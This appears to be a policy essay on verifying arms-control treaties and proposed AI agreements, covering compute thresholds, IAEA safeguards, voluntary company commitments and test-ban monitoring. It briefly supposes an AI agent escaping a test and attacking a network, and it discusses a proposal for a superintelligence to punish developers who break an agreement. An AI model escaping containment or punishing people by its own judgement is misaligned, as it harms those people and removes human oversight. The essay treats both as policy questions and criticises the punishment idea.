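Before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's central limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote that day that experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that talks had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday".

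Both countries can now add warheads without building more launchers. The defence news site TWZ says a Trident II submarine missile can hold up to 14, depending on the type of warhead, but has often carried fewer to keep within the treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, New START's chief American negotiator, warns that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads.

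### Nuclear material by the kilogram

Since 1945, no state has been able to build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nuclear material is therefore more closely tied to the harm than ships or launchers are. The IAEA measures it in *significant quantities*, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. The agency also has *timeliness goals* for how soon it should detect that such an amount has gone missing, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

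| Material | One significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors add the material that has arrived at a plant to the opening stock, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find there. Measurement errors make this difficult at big plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the error can be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved material since inspectors last measured it. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

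Before 1991, this system worked as designed in Iraq and missed a weapons programme. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there, and engineers were installing an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, to the north. The programme used uranium that Iraq had not declared, so the accounts balanced.

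The declared fuel was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from it for a single bomb. Inspections were about six months apart, and Iraq might have removed the fuel between two of them if the Gulf War had not interrupted the programme. More frequent inspections would have addressed this risk. Better accounting could not have found Tarmiya, however, so the IAEA sought the wider access that became the additional protocol.

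In Iran, the agency has lost track of material it had already counted. Its last estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had enriched this uranium to up to 60% uranium-235. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

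By November 2026 inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months, against a timeliness goal of one month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile. This means inspectors can no longer rely on old measurements and would have to find and measure the uranium again.

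Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). More nuclear facilities were attacked in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency is asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards renewed access.

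Iran's case shows a weakness in using nuclear material as a stand-in. Enrichment plants are usually large, but the uranium they produce takes up little space. As metal, 440.9 kg of uranium would fill about 23 litres, or roughly two buckets. The agency can track such a small quantity only while it has unbroken access, and its count of Iran's uranium was out of date as soon as that access ended.

### Why compute looks like a good stand-in

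Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computing went into it. But nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before its developer trains it, and after training it may be too late. They call computational resources "an available proxy" for those abilities.

Compute shares many of the features that made ships and silos countable. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three companies supply most of the fast memory these chips use. Scher and colleagues concede that China has its own emerging supply chain, but they still think monitors could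 follow most new chips from the factory.

Large groups of chips also use a lot of electricity. One H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, and both the building and its power supply are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car can supply.

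Chips are more like nuclear material than battleships, since the factories are easy to spot and the products are small. A treaty that tracked only new chips would also miss the large stock that already exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to find the old chips too, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the total.

Training compute is tied to the harm because models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, an observed pattern known as *scaling laws*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds that most use training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. It also reports the objection that scaling laws are patterns in past data, not laws of nature, which leaves open whether they will last.

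### Estimating the size of a training run

A limit on training needs a unit, and the usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A language model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of the total is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more per parameter.

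A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024.

Inspectors could check such a figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the example would take 16 chips about 72 years, or 16,000 chips about 26 days. If a developer declares a small run but has kept 16,000 chips running for a month, the inspectors should ask what else the chips were used for.

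The formula assumes that the computer uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the estimate Scher and colleagues use. An inspector who used the larger number would get a result about 18 times too high. The formula also leaves out failed runs and later rounds of training, so a treaty has to define which computation counts.

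### What the draft treaties would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. The institute wants to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other states could join. The draft's main rule depends on the size of the training run.

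| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary | Up to 7.3 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |

The ban would start at 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. This rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it might stop people from improving them much. The coalition could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

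To stop developers from training in secret, the draft would require each state to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site within 120 days. The state would have to register every chip there and update the register at least every 90 days. It would need permission to move chips, and even a broken chip would count until inspectors had certified its destruction. The limit of 16 matches the training thresholds, because a developer using one undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to reach the threshold at which training is banned.

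A state could break the agreement quickly at a large declared site. By the same calculation, a cluster of 16,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours. Nuclear inspectors can work with a goal of detecting violations within one month, but monthly AI inspections would be far too late. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of chip use, which raises a problem of secrecy.

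Scher and colleagues do not think limits on chips and training would be enough. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, monitors would have to track ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. So the draft also restricts research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that far fewer are critical to building frontier models.

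The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. The point of limiting a countable stand-in is to avoid monitoring what people know and intend, but the ban requires such monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue some of the forbidden work, and that verifying the ban would be complex and sensitive. They argue reasonably that the compute limit would soon fail without the ban, but this means the plan only partly relies on limiting things that can be counted.

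Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that as of 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree. The draft also rests on the judgement that running the models of August 2025 could not do much to help build superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then. If the judgement no longer holds, monitors would have to check what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would be much harder.

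Other proposals set very different limits. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a global moratorium that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield and colleagues list its threshold as 10²¹ FLOP and those of other proposed agreements as 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for the riskiest general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The example of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed all of these thresholds except the American one.

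The highest proposed treaty threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. The IAEA could base its 25 kg threshold on the physics of a bomb, but nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low threshold to be safe.

Any numerical limit would also need frequent revision. Negotiating START I took nine years, with interruptions, which is far too slow for AI. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Quick revision would help the limit keep up with the technology, though states may hesitate to sign a treaty whose central number can change so quickly.

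Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would rely less on the compute threshold. A developer could exceed the threshold but would have to accept audits of the model and of the company's information security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A badly chosen threshold would do less harm here than in a ban, because a harmless model that crossed it could go ahead after an audit. Dangerous models below the threshold would still escape auditing. The auditors would also have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, although Britain's institute, which would presumably belong to the network, has said that its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

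## The case for agreements that rely on reporting and shared interest

Many international agreements have no inspectors and don't limit anything a satellite could count. Governments report on their own conduct, and officials who work with these agreements generally expect other governments to comply. If those officials are right, states can sometimes govern a problem without being able to check compliance closely, as long as the rules suit everyone who has to follow them.

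The standard defence of this view is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). They argue that government officials are short of time, and that following an existing rule is easier than deciding afresh each month whether to break it. A treaty also binds only the states that consent to it, and long negotiations let them remove terms they could not accept. Nine American departments and agencies had to approve the country's position before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer.

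An agreement also changes how states react to the actions it prohibits. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence would have led to a limited American response, perhaps a similar system. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have endangered US-Soviet cooperation on everything else.

In this view, governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often they fall short because the wording is unclear, the required changes take longer than expected, or they lack the means to comply. A government that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, money and competent regulators. A government that promised safe AI would have the same difficulty, because private companies build most of the leading systems.

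Unclear wording can also make it easier for a state to test a treaty's limits. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes consider this the only alleged Soviet arms violation that was beyond reasonable dispute, and some observers thought that American silence had encouraged it.

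The United States interpreted the same treaty privately. When the Reagan administration developed missile defences in space, a Pentagon legal unit checked each planned test against detailed rules, and Chayes and Chayes say it did so conscientiously. But the rules were secret and often depended on features of the equipment that outsiders could not see. Washington would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on those terms. Even when a state reports on itself honestly, its rivals may be unable to confirm that.

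Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They accept that nobody can prove this, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They adopt the assumption because it is useful for improving treaties.

### Good compliance with easy promises

High compliance may only show that states promised little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school orchestra. If a school board cuts rehearsals by 75% and the orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, the board may conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestra has switched to easier music. States also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect one another to break.

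Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. The treaty holds only if each country expects the other to retaliate against cheating for long enough to wipe out the gain.

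In the model, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5%. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent retaliation would fail. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. But if states signed only treaties with 5% cuts, compliance would be excellent and punishment rare, and the historical record would not show whether they would comply with a 30% cut.

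Both sides of this debate accept that compliance is common, but they disagree about what this proves. Simmons, reviewing the research, notes that even some leading realists, who think states follow their interests, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

### How to tell the difference

The most direct test is to estimate what a state would have done without the agreement. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant and signs a treaty to emit no more than 80 in five years. If its emissions were already falling by 4% a year, they would have reached about 82 without the treaty, so the target required a further cut of about 2 units. If they were rising by 4% a year, they would have reached about 122, and the same target required a cut of about 42. The treaty text and the compliance record would be identical in both cases.

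Many arms agreements do poorly on this test. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, and its limits matched what both sides already planned to build. Downs and colleagues similarly criticize the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. A treaty can also require too little to solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

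Another test is whether agreements need stronger enforcement as their promises become more demanding. Trade enforcement did get stronger. Under the old trade rules, an accused country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects or the offender puts things right. This shows that governments wanted stronger enforcement for deeper promises, but not that the promises would have failed without it.

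The breaches themselves are also informative. If a treaty asks for little, nobody has much reason to cheat deliberately, so calculated cheating suggests that the limits were a real constraint. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had plenty of it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Vague wording does not explain those figures, and neither does incapacity. (Downs and colleagues also count the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan built after leaving the treaties.)

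Downs and colleagues have the better argument about the evidence, because a good record on easy promises is weak evidence that states will keep hard ones. But they do not show that states always break hard promises without formal enforcement. A government may keep one because it expects its rival to respond to a breach, and Dai cites the work of Downs and colleagues as evidence that this expectation helped sustain some American and Soviet arms agreements. This informal punishment still depends on someone noticing the breach.

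### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Washington and Moscow made one of their largest changes to their nuclear forces without a treaty or inspectors. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had many thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, meaning short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, and some were in republics about to become independent. President George H. W. Bush wanted them back under secure control.

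On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons and asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev responded with his own promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

| Type of weapon | American promise | Soviet and Russian promise |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles on land | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too |
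| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all, destroy many | Remove all, destroy a third |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None | Destroy half |
| Bombs and missiles for shorter-range aircraft | Keep bombs in Europe | Destroy half |

Both governments acted quickly. By the middle of 1992, the United States had removed its land-based weapons from Europe and South Korea and its tactical weapons from ships. Moscow had brought the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics to Russia.

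The number of weapons Russia destroyed is much less certain. Neither government had to declare how many it had at the start, and outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. Russia later said that it had cut its stock by three-quarters. Even if that was true, it could have had anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,500 weapons left, depending on the estimate. In 2004, the American official Stephen Rademaker expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Russia replied that they had been goodwill gestures, not obligations.

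By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the American promise was probably not very deep. The army and navy had less and less use for these weapons, and it was worth giving them up to get Soviet warheads out of unstable places. It is harder to say what Moscow would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues raise the same problem about other arms agreements of the period, because judging their depth means asking what a political system that no longer existed would have done without them.

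The withdrawals worked because each government wanted its own weapons moved as well as its rival's. The arrangement also left each free to change its mind, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

### Locks that a rival would want to copy

In the early 1960s, the United States helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to control Soviet nuclear weapons better. American engineers had developed the *permissive action link*, a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher authorities. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear it.

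The United States did not need to inspect Soviet weapons for locks, because the Soviet government had its own reasons to install them. A rogue Soviet officer with a nuclear weapon would have threatened Moscow's authority as well as American cities, and the government would have gained nothing by pretending its weapons were locked. The basic idea can also be stated in one sentence, and a competent engineer can design a lock from it without seeing an American one. Soviet weapons later had such locks, though it is difficult to establish how much American advice contributed.

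The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that complex safety technology is much harder to share. Later locks were placed deep inside the warhead so that anyone who tried to bypass them would disable it. Fitting one requires detailed knowledge of the weapon, and some of the skill comes only from working with people who have done it before. The donor may reveal how its own warheads work, and the recipient may have to reveal its designs. This kind of technology can't be shared through a speech, though scientists who already know and trust one another can sometimes share it.

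The transparency-security trade-off made both the United States and Pakistan wary of sharing nuclear security technology, even though both governments wanted Pakistan's weapons to be secure. After 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure them, according to Sanger and Broad's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), but it did not share the locks it used on its own weapons. Some American officials feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch that could turn their weapons off.

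### Which AI measures need checking

The case of the locks suggests sorting AI safety measures by who pays and who benefits. Suppose a test costs a developer $10 million and saves it an expected $15 million in lawsuits, lost customers and stolen technology. The developer should run the test even if nobody is checking. Another measure might also cost $10 million but save the developer only $4 million and everyone else $20 million. Society gains, but the developer loses $6 million. Competitors who skip the measure avoid that loss, so each developer will want proof that the others are paying too.

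The disadvantage of adopting a measure also depends on what competitors do. A three-month delay for further testing may hurt a company little if every leading company waits, but a great deal if one does not. Measures that slow a company down therefore need far more checking than measures that protect it.

Support for a pause also depends on beliefs about danger. A company or government that thinks an AI system could escape its control will see a pause partly as self-protection, while one that dismisses the risk will see only what it would lose. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns. Even without a treaty, developers sometimes accept delays that set them back, but nobody can count on a rival to reach the same judgement about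 its own model.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

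OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

In theory, companies will protect their weights unprompted, because a thief who steals the weights has stolen the product. The low score is only weak evidence against this, since the study measured what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero. Companies also have some reason to keep quiet about their defences, and some publish the weights of many of their models and may see less need to guard them. The score does show that companies did not disclose enough for the public to judge their security. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify.

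### What the White House Accord adds

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), six companies promised to set up internal controls and have internal teams and outside auditors assess them. A committee of each company's board is to review the results. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promised steps into law.

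The accord had no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

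An outsider will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor can establish that a model is safe. The accord also allows the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe, since two companies could interpret "robust internal controls" very differently.

The accord requires little so far by the depth test. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had already promised to. OpenAI decided to hold back its model the day before the signing, so the accord should not get credit for that decision. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). That is a fair defence if later versions require more. Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that a loose agreement can begin more serious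 work on a problem.

Secrecy would make that progress harder to judge. A separate voluntary framework, which supports a June 2026 executive order, covers how the federal government reviews frontier models. The government had kept it confidential, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates, asked Trump to publish it. If outsiders don't know what companies have agreed to, researchers cannot score them as Wang and colleagues did, and a foreign government has even less information to judge them by.

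### Washington, Beijing and the Manchester Compact

The accord binds no Chinese company, and the US and Chinese governments have made only modest agreements between themselves. During Xi Jinping's September visit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical and set no limits on AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026".

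A channel for reporting AI incidents suits an agreement without inspectors. If an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and attacks a Chinese network, Washington has good reason to tell Beijing quickly that the attack was an accident, and Beijing would have the same reason if the roles were reversed. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Each government has less incentive to report an incident the other has not noticed, because doing so means admitting a failure that might have stayed secret.

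There is less shared interest in slowing down. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Days later Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate much with China by saying that the United States was ahead and asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who thinks this way might accept a hotline but would see little reason to limit AI development.

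On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

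Some of these requests would be much harder for governments to meet than others. Promising to use AI for good purposes requires almost nothing of them, and disclosing incidents causes some embarrassment. Human oversight could become a burden as AI agents take on more work, because a company that waits for a person to approve each step will be slower than one that does not. Independent checks raise the problem of secrets again. If the compact ended up relying mainly on national reports, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does, governments would probably keep the easy promises but might not keep the harder ones.

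American support is also uncertain. In February 2026 the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the country's position as a "rejection of global governance" of AI. In September, under the American presidency, the G20 adopted a text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), but it opens with productivity and economic growth. Britain would be asking the G20 to put control first.

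### A penalty for whoever defects

All these arrangements lack a penalty large enough to deter a company or government that expects to win the race. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the future AI system should impose this penalty. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks an agreement on building superintelligence should lose more than they gained. If a defector built a superintelligence that shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it could refuse to reward its makers or punish them.

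Developers would know this before they started. The declaration would probably be in the system's training text, and it would be hard to remove if it were widely known. It would support whatever rules states and companies agreed on, and Manheim does not try to say what those rules should be.

If the system only took away what a developer gained by cheating, a developer that saw any chance of avoiding the penalty would still expect to gain. If the developer put the chance of punishment at one in four, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain to deter it. Manheim is right to ask for a penalty larger than the advantage, but nobody can say how likely a system that does not yet exist would be to impose it.

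Manheim concedes that a system might be loyal only to its makers, or not aligned well enough to care about the agreement, and replies that building such a system would be foolish and self-defeating. That is probably true, but the people most likely to defect are those confident that their system will do what they want. The proposal would take very little effort to adopt, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives "at least marginally". But the proposal also requires people to trust a superintelligent system to judge and punish them, which many supporters of an agreement would see as part of the danger.

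## How much doubt treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons have accepted

Governments can penalize cheating only if they detect it. They have accepted very different amounts of doubt about whether others are obeying the bans on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons. They have argued since the 1950s over how small a nuclear explosion monitors must be able to detect, but they banned biological weapons without appointing any inspectors.

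### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from outside the testing country, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that in March 1963 the US government believed the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

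The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and it haggled with the Soviet Union over the number of visits. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year in reply to an American proposal for 20, and in November 1961 it withdrew the offer, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. A misunderstanding revived the idea after the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Dean had offered two to four visits, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. Dean and an aide remembered saying eight to ten, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

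Suppose that instruments recorded 100 unidentified tremors a year, and that 10 of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 53% chance. The difference between the two offers could therefore have mattered a good deal, but better seismology might have mattered more. If scientists could rule out 80 of the 90 earthquakes from a distance, three visits among the remaining 20 sites would have an 89% chance of finding at least one test.

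Neither government seems to have reached its number this way. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Khrushchev said more than three visits would amount to spying. He was more interested in placing a few automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought inspectors would still be needed because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

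When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors. Within ten days they had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, while American officials were already preparing a new series of underground tests. Governments had avoided doubt about compliance by allowing the tests they could not verify. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but both sides could go on developing weapons.

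### The quarrel over Soviet yields

Eleven years later, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to a *yield*, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75, and President Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismometers outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting American weapons programmes than with verification.

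Seismologists around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The difficulty was measuring it accurately enough to know whether it had been 150 kilotons or 200. They estimated yields with a formula of the form

M = A + B log₁₀ q + bias correction

M is the magnitude of the seismic signal and q is the yield in kilotons. Scientists derive A and B from explosions of known yield, and most of the American data came from Nevada. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. Analysts who left out the bias correction would therefore overestimate Soviet yields.

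American scientists had known about this bias since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The United States classified its values for A and B, but if B were 0.8, an error of less than half a unit of magnitude would have produced this result. A 100-kiloton Soviet test with the same bias would have looked like 375 kilotons.

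The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* cites Soviet tests whose mid-range yield estimates were well above the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, reply that the claims of cheating came from not allowing properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons even with the best correction. Imperfect measurement would be expected to produce such results, since if a country set off ten explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, about five of the estimates would be too high. The overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

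The two governments had foreseen part of the problem and agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under a provision that became known as the "whoops" clause. They had also agreed to exchange data about their test sites, including the yields of past explosions, which would have helped each side work out the correction. But they were to exchange the data only after ratification, and American doubts about Soviet yields delayed ratification. The two sides did not exchange the data that could have reduced those doubts until June 1988.

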